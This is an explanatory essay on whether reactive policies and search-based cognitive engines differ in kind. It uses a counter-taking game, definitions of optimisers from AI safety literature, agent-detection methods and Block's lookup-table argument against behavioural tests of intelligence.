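# Policies and cognitive processes: a difference of kind or of degree?

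## Policies, procedures and search

An animal, a person or a computer program can arrive at its next action in two ways that look very different. It can respond with a reaction that is already in place, as a thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set point. Or it can predict where several possible actions would lead and choose the one with the best result, as a chess program does when it runs through moves and replies. Psychologists call these habit and deliberation, and computer scientists distinguish reactive agents from planning agents. Researchers disagree about whether these are two kinds of thing or two ends of a scale, and about whether a rich enough set of reactions would itself be a thinking system.

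Part of the disagreement is about words. "Policy" sometimes means what an agent does in each situation, and sometimes a way of choosing what to do without thought. An argument that switches between these meanings can seem to prove things it doesn't, so the definitions come first.

### The function and the procedure

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a policy is a function from what an agent has observed so far to what it does next. *Policies*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a person who hears a weather forecast and decides whether to bring an umbrella. The forecast has three possible values and the person has two choices for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. These include "always bring it" and the perverse "bring it only if the forecast is sunny". An agent with *a* available actions after each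 of *h* possible histories has *a* to the power *h* policies, so the number grows quickly. The section's other example has only two yes-or-no decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help, but allows 1,024 policies.

A policy in this sense doesn't specify how the agent gets from the observation to the action. A procedure does, and many procedures can compute the same policy. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw the same distinction in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook, where they call the policy the "agent function" and the procedure the "agent program". Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If there is, it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. The program takes one line, but the function is much larger because it assigns an action to every sequence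 of observations the machine could have. With four possible observations at each step, there are over a million sequences of length ten, and a full table of the function would be infinite unless the length were limited.

Russell and Norvig add that an experimenter could in principle fill in such a table from outside, by feeding the machine every sequence and noting what it does. The finished table would describe the machine's behaviour completely but contain no information about its internal workings.

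It follows that every deterministic procedure computes some policy. A chess program may examine millions of positions before it moves, but it still returns one move for each possible history of the game, and that mapping is its policy. (If the program uses chance, the policy maps histories to probabilities of actions, and the experimenter would have to try each sequence many times.) The same is true of a *cognitive engine*, a procedure that uses a model of the world and a represented goal to work out what to do. It is therefore confused to ask whether something is a policy or a cognitive engine, since a cognitive engine has a policy, just as a thermostat does. If there is a difference of kind, it is between two sorts of procedure.

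Turner (2023) uses the word differently, recommending "policy" in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* because it is neutral. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, usually call the trained system an "agent", which Turner compares to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal" before the investigation has started. In his usage, a policy may turn out to plan internally, for instance by searching three steps deep for the action that leads to the most diamonds, and one has to look inside it to find out.

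Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) also uses "policy" for things that may or may not be agents. His policies, however, have an internal state and a structure of measurable length. Two of them could therefore behave identically and still differ, which makes them procedures rather than functions.

Other writers reserve "policy" for the fixed and unthinking case. This understandable habit comes from game-playing programs, where the "policy network" proposes moves before any lookahead begins, and the lookahead has a different name. Readers used to that convention will take "it is only a policy" to mean that nothing in the system deliberates, but in the neutral sense the phrase leaves open how the system works internally. It is safer to keep the neutral sense, using "policy" for the function alone and "procedure" for whatever computes it.

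### One game, three procedures

A simple game shows how much two procedures with the same policy can differ. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson uses it as the opening example in his lecture notes, *Game Theory*. The game is convenient because a player needs to know only the size of the pile, so a single number can replace the long history of observations.

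The plainest procedure is a lookup table with one entry for each pile size:

| Counters in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters to take | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | … | 1 | 1 |

The player counts the pile, finds the column and reads off the number. Someone who did not know what it takes to win could do this and beat any opponent starting from 21.

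A player without the table could search. With five counters left, the player can take one, two or three. Taking two or three leaves a pile the opponent can clear, so the player takes one, leaving four. The opponent must then leave one, two or three, and the player takes whatever remains. In general, the player follows every move and reply until the pile is empty, notes who took the last counter, and works backwards from the results to classify each earlier pile. A pile is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent with a lost pile, and otherwise it is lost.

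From five counters there are 13 complete lines of play. From 21 there are 223,317. The figure comes from counting the ordered ways to write 21 as a sum of ones, twos and threes, a sequence that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists in OEIS's *Tribonacci numbers*. Each term is the sum of the three before it, for a reason the game makes plain: the first move leaves 20, 19 or 18 counters, and those piles have 121,415, 66,012 and 35,890 lines of play. Every extra counter multiplies the total by about 1.84. A full search works through all of this and returns "take one". (A search that stored the result for each pile size would have far less to do.)

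To apply the rule "leave a multiple of 4", the player divides the size of the pile by four and takes the remainder. Dividing 21 by four leaves a remainder of one, so the player takes one counter and leaves 20. The rule works because a player who has left a multiple of 4 can always do so again. If the opponent takes *x* counters, then 4 − *x* is also a legal move, as the mathematics teaching site nzmaths explains in its version of the game, and the two moves together remove four. The player leaves 16, then 12, 8, 4 and finally 0, and so takes the last counter.

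When the pile is a multiple of 4, there is no remainder to take, and every move loses against good play. The table lists "take one" in those columns. If the rule and the search also take one in those cases, all three procedures compute exactly the same policy. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell them apart, but timing the moves or changing the rules of the game would help.

The rule is neither a table nor a search. It has no separate entry for each pile size, and it works as well for 4,001 counters as for 21. A player who divides by four doesn't consider candidate moves or imagine replies. *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search*, a textbook chapter on functions that map a situation directly to an action, also lists lookup tables separately from functions with adjustable parameters, though it warns that the categories overlap.

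A *reactive procedure* produces its output without comparing candidate actions. The term covers lookup tables, fixed formulas and rules such as Altair's example, "stay against the left wall," which will get a walker to the end of any maze without loops and needs neither a map nor a plan. Arguments about thinking machines often overlook this range and treat retrieval from storage as the only alternative to deliberation.

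However, players can follow the same rule using different procedures. One player could obey "leave a multiple of 4" by imagining each of the three moves and checking which one leaves a multiple of 4. That player compares candidate moves one step ahead, while a player who takes the remainder after dividing by 4 compares none. Whether an agent searches depends on the steps it carries out, and even an exact description of the result may not show which steps those were.

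### Search at the moment of choice and search in the making

The player who takes the remainder doesn't need to compare moves because somebody else did so earlier. Ferguson derives the rule by working backward from the end of the game. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves the opponent one of those piles, so the player to move loses. Five, six and seven are won, because from each of them a player can leave four. Eight is lost, and the pattern repeats. This derivation is a search that compares the outcomes of moves and replies, and it was done before play began. A *game theory worksheet* from the University of Colorado leads students through a similar process in a game with chips. They stop drawing a new tree of moves for every pile, fill in a chart of winning piles with the help of earlier columns, and finally guess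 at a rule they can play by without the tree.

In *run-time search*, the agent generates several candidate actions or plans at the moment of choice, evaluates them and selects one. *Search in the making* is any comparison of alternatives that went into producing the procedure the agent now runs. A programmer or mathematician may have done the comparing, as in Ferguson's derivation, or it may have happened in training. For example, a learning program could start with a random table for the counter game, play many thousands of games, and adjust the entries according to which ones preceded wins. The program would never look ahead during a game, but the finished table would be good because training had compared better and worse entries over many games.

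A table that plays well almost certainly has some such history. If a table may contain any legal move at each pile size from 1 to 21, there are about 2.3 billion possible tables. Only 243 of them make the winning move wherever one exists, and these differ only at the five lost piles. A table filled in at random would have roughly a 1 in 9.6 million chance of being among them. A competent table is therefore good evidence that a search happened somewhere, though it provides no evidence that one is happening now.

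Evolution is the other main source of ready-made procedures. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If somebody removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. In their account, evolution built an assumption into the beetle's behaviour, and the behaviour fails when the assumption is false. Over many generations, natural selection in effect compared beetles that plugged their nests and beetles that did not, while the individual beetle, on this account, compares nothing.

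Distinguishing search during training from search by the trained system resolves many apparent disagreements. A review posted under Turner's essay proposes that an agent is a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to generate plans towards a goal, and carries out those plans. The reviewer argues that the training algorithm fits this definition much better than the system it produces, because training generates the plan, the trained policy is the plan, and using the trained system carries it out. Whether the trained system is also an agent then depends on whether it can learn and make new plans in a new environment, which the reviewer thinks is far from obvious. The distinction between training and the trained system is less sharp for systems that keep learning while in use.

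Neither kind of search requires the other. The full search of the counter game needs only the rules of play and a programmer to write the loop; nobody has to find good moves in advance. The remainder rule needs no search during play, because the good moves were worked out beforehand. A chess program can have both, if training has tuned its judgement of positions and it still examines thousands of them before each move. So "it was optimised to win" can be true of a system when "it is optimising" is false, and inferring the second from the first needs a further premise.

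Researchers still dispute whether a line separates procedures that work out what to do from procedures that merely react, or whether intermediate cases fill the space between them. They also dispute where known agents fall, including rats in mazes, people with settled habits, and neural networks trained on games or text. They can make progress on this second question without an agreed line by testing for particular abilities. A third question is what depends on the answer. Russell and Norvig describe the word "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world in two. They observe that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types in 2 + 2, but that this would not help anyone understand the calculator. A line between reacting and working things out could be just as useless, unless crossing it changes some prediction about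 a system's behaviour or some judgement about how to treat or control it.

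## Definitions of a search-based engine

Several researchers have tried to define exactly what a procedure must do to count as working out its actions. Some definitions concern the steps the procedure carries out, and others concern only the resulting behaviour. Most exclude a bottle cap and include a chess program, but they differ on many cases in between.

### Internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans or strategies. Many later writers respond to this definition.

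In the counter game, the full search meets this definition. Its options are the legal moves, and its objective is the line of the program that checks who took the last counter. The lookup table and the remainder rule do not meet it. Hubinger and colleagues add that a tabular model, which learns the correct output separately for every input, will never be an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself does not search. On their account, most organisms, including plants, likewise follow heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains also run searches of their own. When training searches over procedures and finds one that itself searches, they call that procedure a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and the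 standard it uses its *mesa-objective*.

The mesa-objective differs from the *behavioural objective*, which is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Only an optimizer has a mesa-objective, whereas even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it can be said to aim at whatever it does.

The definition is less exact than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which would make it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They also assume that search gives a system coherent goals, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

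Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) responds to this definition, which he thinks covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process constructs an option, learns how good it is and tries again. It can try any option at any time without changing the value of the others, and only the final output matters. In *control*, a process has a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly several routes and keep the best one, so it has to steer by what its sensors detect, and each correction affects what it can do next.

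The difference between selection and control affects how one would measure success. In selection, the options and the scoring are given, so one can compare the output with a random option. In control, one has to decide what else the system might have done, and perhaps also guess its goal.

Demski uses five cases to ask when a controller becomes something like an agent. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, and corrects the temperature when it drifts. Real thermostats store their target temperature, but Demski imagines more complex ones in which so many sensors and actuators interact that no single part stores it. He compares plants to very complex thermostats of this sort, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile also has a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. It probably steers by formula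 rather than by comparing alternative courses, though Demski says he isn't sure about actual missiles. A chess program is a controller too, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by selection.

Only the chess program among these five is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the word. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before they meet that definition.

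Demski also tries several sharp criteria for separating selection from control, and finds a counterexample to each. One candidate is that selection has perfect feedback about its options and control does not. However, gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, often works from imperfect feedback and still looks like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another candidate is that in selection, one choice does not affect the next. A gambler who picks repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time, but Demski still counts this as control because the gambler actually wins or loses on every pull. His best candidate is that only the end result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample, since he regards it as obviously selection although it never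 stops to deliver a final result.

Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two types of analysis rather than two types of object. A chess program is a controller when we ask how it will do against a human opponent, and a selection process when we examine its tree of moves. He says he is probably still somewhat confused about this. The objects still differ in some ways, because an analyst can find candidate moves and scores inside the chess program but, as Demski notes, has to postulate such parts for controllers that lack them.

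### Optimising now or in advance

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) draws the line according to when the optimisation happens. A *direct* optimiser solves each problem as it comes up:

`y*(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y)`

Here *x* is the situation, *y* is a possible response, and the loss *L* is a number that is lower for better responses. "Argmin" means the *y* that makes the loss smallest. An *amortised* optimiser instead applies a function *f*, whose parameters θ somebody has fitted beforehand to make the average loss small over many situations:

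`θ* = argmin over θ of the average over x of L(x, f(x; θ))`

`response to x = f(x; θ*)`

Both formulas contain an argmin, but the direct optimiser computes one for every new situation, while the amortised optimiser uses a single argmin over θ, computed during training. *Amortisation* means optimising in advance, by learning or evolution, so that each later decision takes little computation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a network trained on images of handwritten digits. The fitted function handled a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

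In the counter game, *x* is the size of the pile and *y* is the number of counters to take. The loss is 0 if the move leaves the opponent a lost pile and 1 otherwise. A direct optimiser computes this loss for each legal move on its turn. An amortised optimiser's form depends on the kind of function being fitted. If *f* has a separate parameter for each pile from 1 to 21, fitting it produces the lookup table. If *f* is "divide by *m* and take the remainder", with *m* as the only parameter, fitting it gives *m* = 4, which is the rule. Millidge's distinction therefore classes both the table and the rule as amortised, although they will behave differently at a pile that was not in the training set.

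Millidge illustrates the contrast by imagining unlimited computation. A direct optimiser would then find the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one would find only the best fit to the solutions in its data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, but an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Millidge bases several predictions about safety on this contrast. One commenter replied that the contrast depends on how the unlimited computation is used. If it were used to generate more experience, the amortised optimiser's data could include the solutions that a direct optimiser would find.

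Many systems combine search with learned estimates. Millidge observes that modern planners generally start from a learned guess about which actions are promising, and use a learned estimate of a position's value to avoid searching every line to the end. Amos calls a model *fully amortised* if it never evaluates the objective after training, and *semi-amortised* if it still does, usually repeatedly. For example, a semi-amortised model might start with a learned first answer and then adjust it a fixed number of times, each time in the direction that lowers the loss.

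Whether a procedure uses its objective at run time is a clearer criterion than most in this area. It differs slightly from whether the procedure compares options, because a model that makes a single adjustment has used the objective without comparing two finished answers.

### Search that accepts a goal

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) argues that people and good algorithms rarely plan by listing candidates and discarding the bad ones, although many people picture search this way ("babble and prune"). Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that their calendar is full and find a free hour, then pick a shop near wherever they will be, then realise they should go straight home afterwards because of the frozen food. Each step rules out many plans that the person never considers individually.

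Wentworth therefore defines *general-purpose search* by what goes in and what comes out. It takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range of possible ones, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He calls such a process *retargetable*, because one can give it a different goal and it will plan for that instead. A route-finding program that can plan from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and may do so as one step in solving the longer problem. (He also argues that training will tend to produce this kind of search because it is compact.)

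Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that the definition is too general. For example, the least-squares formula takes any set of points and returns the straight line that minimises the squared errors, without generating and evaluating candidate lines. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for algorithms that evaluate candidates.

The counter game has a formula of the same kind. The number of counters to take is the remainder when the size of the pile minus *g* is divided by four, where *g* is 0 if taking the last counter wins and 1 if it loses. This formula takes the goal as an input and gives the right move in either game, whenever there is one, without comparing anything. Wentworth's requirement of a "fairly broad range" of goals presumably excludes it, but he does not specify how many goals would be enough.

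### Definitions from behaviour

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from what its designer built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if an observer can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally, without first settling whether it really has beliefs.

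By this standard even a thermostat can qualify. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett spells out such a description, in which the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett wants a further condition, which he calls unity. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and a physiologist who described the mechanisms would probably find nothing that united these behaviours and set them apart from the rest. The goal of getting food does unite them, so it helps an observer make predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A thermostat has only one mechanism, which already explains all of its behaviour.

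Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two families of hypotheses about a system. A *device* hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will take the best actions for reaching it, apart from a certain proportion of mistakes. If the two families start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

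`P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)`

where *G* is the probability that the agent hypotheses together assigned to the observed actions, and *D* is the probability that the device hypotheses assigned to them. Within a family, simpler hypotheses can get more weight. In one version, a device whose description takes *n* bits has a weight of 2 to the power −*n*, so each extra bit halves it.

They tested the method on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The device hypotheses chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by roughly 900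 to one. The calculation still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. Random movement was given a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, although neither family of hypotheses predicted it well.

In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent hypotheses predicted this path much better than the device hypotheses if they allowed for changes of goal, but worse if they did not. So observers who consider different hypotheses can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

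Orseau and colleagues disagree most sharply with Hubinger and colleagues about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network can play well without the lookahead it normally runs with. Orseau and colleagues describe the network as entirely reactive, yet they think there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. If the network is entirely reactive, it is not an optimizer as *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines the term.

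Both claims can be true, because Orseau and colleagues classify policies, while Hubinger and colleagues classify procedures. In the original counter game, the table, the rule and the search make the same moves, so any method that uses only the moves must give all three the same score.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency depends on a frame, meaning a set of prior choices about where the system ends, which variables could cause its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the "goal" of 20 degrees unless some principle rules that out. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal definition of frames for later work.

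The internal definitions also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A bottle cap and its designer, taken as one system, contain a search. But once everyone agrees to consider only the program that is now running, whether it generates moves and compares them is a question of fact.

### Five objects

The table applies the definitions to Demski's cases. Demski classifies all five, and Hubinger and colleagues discuss the bottle cap and plants. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the target". The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

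| | Internal search for an explicit objective | Selection or control | Direct or amortised | General-purpose search | Agent or device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither, or barely control | Its designer optimised it in advance | No | Device |
| Thermostat | No | Control | Amortised | No | Knife edge |
| Plant | No | Control | Amortised, by evolution | No | Depends on how much one goal predicts |
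| Guided missile | No, if it steers by formula | Control, with a world model | Amortised, if it steers by formula | No, it accepts only one kind of goal | Probably agent |
| Chess program | Yes | Control that uses selection | Direct, usually with amortised parts | Only within chess | Agent |

The definitions differ mainly in how they classify the plant and the missile. A plant doesn't appear to store a target anywhere, so it fails any definition that requires a represented goal, but one could still predict some of its growth by assuming that it seeks light. The missile has a represented target and a model for following it, and lacks only the comparison of alternatives. It isn't an optimizer, but it comes close to being a cognitive engine, which uses a model and a goal to work out what to do. Whether it is a cognitive engine depends on whether calculating a course from a formula counts as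 working out what to do.

A system can meet one half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition without meeting the other. A thermostat, for example, explicitly represents its target temperature but does not search.

### Two tests on the counter game

These objects differ in so many ways that it is hard to see which difference matters. In the counter game, one can start from three procedures with the same policy and change one thing at a time.

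Suppose first that the player who takes the last counter now loses. With six counters left, the table and the rule both still give two as the number to take, which leaves four. The opponent takes three, and the player has to take the last one. The right move is to take one and leave five, because the player can then leave a single counter whatever the opponent does. A player can now force a win from 15 of the 21 pile sizes, and the old table and rule give a losing move at all 15. The search needs one change, in the line that decides who won a finished game, and then finds the right moves by the same steps as before.

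With the original goal restored, if the opponent begins by taking one counter from a pile of 40, the player faces 39 counters, and the table has no column for 39. The remainder rule still works. Dividing 39 by four gives a remainder of three, so the player takes three counters and leaves 36. The search returns the same move, provided it stores its results or has time for about 13 billion lines of play.

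| Procedure | Taking the last counter loses | Pile of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Fails | Fails |
| Remainder rule | Fails | Succeeds |
| Search | Succeeds, given the new goal | Succeeds, given enough time |

Testing a procedure on a larger pile shows whether it depends on a regularity that extends beyond the cases somebody prepared for. Changing the goal shows whether the procedure derives its moves from a replaceable goal. An experimenter who tried only larger piles would class the rule with the search, and might conclude that any system that copes with new situations must be planning.

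Both tests check only the procedure's behavior, so neither can establish that a search took place. The formula with *g* in it passes both. A player with two tables, one for each goal, would also pass the changed-goal test. A search could fail that test if its programmer had built assumptions about who wins into many parts of the code. Success is better evidence of search when there are many new goals and nobody could have prepared for them, which is also why Wentworth asks for a broad range of goals.

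### What counts as search

Most of these definitions depend on the word "search", and several researchers complain that no definition of it covers all its forms. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay about how to find search inside neural networks, says "We don't even know what 'search' is." People agree that some examples count as search, such as programs that explore a tree of moves, but they disagree about evolution and gradient descent.

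People also search through things other than solutions. Before considering any move, a chess player may look for threats, knowing that any good plan must deal with them. A researcher who looked for a list of candidate moves in a network could therefore miss a search in another form.

Even looking something up can involve a search. Leon Lang pointed out in a comment on Wentworth's essay that a program that shows which shops are open has to go through a database to find them. In the counter game, a player who runs a finger along the table is searching for the column that matches the pile, but is not searching for a good move or scoring any column by how well it would turn out. So a useful definition has to state what the candidates are and what standard the system applies to them, as the definition of run-time search does.

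*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to define search in a way that covers every kind. It begins with methods that have little in common. Babble and prune generates many options and keeps the best. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single option. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. The essay lists ten kinds of step a search might use, including generating, merging, comparing and eliminating options. It then defines search, roughly, as forming sets of options for actions, outcomes or points in between, and repeatedly turning them into new sets until one action is left.

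The essay calls this definition "useless" because it is too broad to help anyone recognise search in a network. It also doesn't clearly separate search from control, since one could describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". A narrower definition would be easier to apply, but it would miss any network whose method did not resemble a familiar algorithm. The essay recommends looking instead for individual steps, such as evaluating or modifying an option, because these have tighter definitions. It also warns that a network could search piecemeal without any consistent objective, so finding the search might not reveal a goal.

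## The lookup table that behaves like a thinker

The table for the counter game is only a line long, but in principle somebody could make one for conversation, with a reply to anything a person might say. Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He thought it obvious that the machine would not be thinking, although nobody could tell this from its replies, and he concluded that thinking depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

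### Block's machine

Block argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. A very simple program might fool a gullible judge, so Block replaces the judge's verdict with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than something else.

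Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. A typist can produce only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which everything one party says makes sense. For consistency, the team might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those.

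Block also describes a version that stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on until the hour is up. Russell and Norvig described the same kind of table for the vacuum cleaner.

In Block's view the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lookup table can match any behaviour of limited length.
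2. The table does not think.
3. So two systems can behave alike in every situation that might arise, although one of them thinks and the other does not.

Block calls the view he is defending *psychologism*. In the terms used so far, it means that thinking depends on the procedure, so the policy alone doesn't settle whether a system thinks.

He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, retrieving them from storage, doesn't count as intelligence. He allows that thinkers can work in different ways, and says it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to imaginary Martians who behave like humans but have very different psychological mechanisms. He suggests that intelligence takes a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this is. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether a reactive procedure such as the remainder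 rule could be rich enough, or whether only search would do.

### What the table can match

The claim that a table can match any behaviour depends on the time limit, because without one the tree would have no end and no finite table could hold it. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could pass a test that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. A critic might answer that death and boredom only interrupt a human capacity for language that is itself unlimited. Block accepts that this may be so. But anyone who says it is describing mental mechanisms and separating them from whatever interferes with them, and someone who defines intelligence by behaviour is not entitled to do that.

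A convincing table also has to get the timing right. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If the machine typed both answers equally fast, the judge would notice. So each stored reply must include the time at which to type each character. With those times stored, timing wouldn't help to identify the table here, though it could help to tell the table from the search in the counter game.

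Changing the goal wouldn't help either. In the counter game, a new goal exposed the table because nobody had prepared for it. In Block's test, the judge would have to type the new rules, and the programmers have already stored sensible replies to them and to every move that might follow.

Block thinks the same method would work for a robot. Suppose its eyes, like a film camera, passed on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, and so is the number of sequences the eyes could pass on in a given time. The programmers could in principle store a movement for each sequence.

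### The size of the table

The difficulty is the number of entries. With 30 symbols, there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible strings of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page of text. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the number of meaningful conversations is still too large. Block supposes, quite arbitrarily as he says, that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 strings. The tree needs far fewer entries, but still about 10^750, because the programmers choose only one reply to each remark and so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply.

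McDermott's count is higher because he lets the judge type longer messages. He allows 50 exchanges, with about 10^367 possible judge messages in each. He gives the total as 10^17,500, although his figures multiply out to 10^18,350. For comparison, he estimates the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

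The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. In 2007 he published an estimate of less than a minute. He repeated and extended the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

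A store that filled the whole universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, would run out of room after 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and so a thousand times larger in volume, would add only 0.6 seconds. The machine also has to fetch its reply from wherever it is stored, and no signal travels faster than light, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

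Shieber calls memorisation the best argument against behavioural tests of intelligence. But he concludes in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a machine that relied on memorisation could pass only a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

### Whether physical impossibility matters

Block anticipated this objection and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it, even if nobody could build the machine. He adds that the obstacles to building it come from physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and human minds could still work as they do now.

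The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, respond that Turing never defined thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. McDermott says he doesn't see what difference this makes, but it changes which cases matter. Someone who defines thinking as the capacity for sensible conversation has to account for every coherent case, including Block's, while someone who treats sensible conversation as good evidence of thinking has to consider only machines that could actually exist. Shieber's figures show that Block's machine couldn't exist in the actual world.

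The evidence also depends on the judge being unpredictable. An hour's conversation uses only about 50 stored replies, which would fit in a tiny table, but nobody could know in advance which 50 to store. A table that covered half of what the judge might say at each turn would get through all 50 turns about once in 10^15 attempts.

Block also thinks that programmers might shrink the table until it became physically possible. They could restrict the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, let the machine make mistakes and lose track of the conversation as people do, and add tricks from simple chatbots. McDermott objects that the tricks change what kind of machine it is. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A programmer could merge them by saving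 the name in memory and inserting it in the answer. This removes an enormous number of branches, but the machine now keeps track of a fact about the judge. With enough changes like this, the programmers would be doing ordinary research in artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that the result didn't think.

One could instead build efficiency into the definition of intelligence. Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference, preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek also want any program that takes the test to be of reasonable size. Such a definition excludes the table, but Block answers that adopting it concedes his point, because it places a condition on how the machine produces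 its replies.

Block also doubts that efficiency is enough for intelligence. He imagines a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. Its work need not grow exponentially as the conversation goes on, but he thinks it is arguably not intelligent. He admits that he gives only part of an argument for this. The example is much less convincing than the table, because the computer does work something out in order to reply.

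### Whether the table thinks

According to McDermott, nearly everyone who hears the argument agrees that the table doesn't think. Block supports this by arguing that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it and put it on the tape, and the others might say how clever that colleague is. He also compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, until someone finds out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

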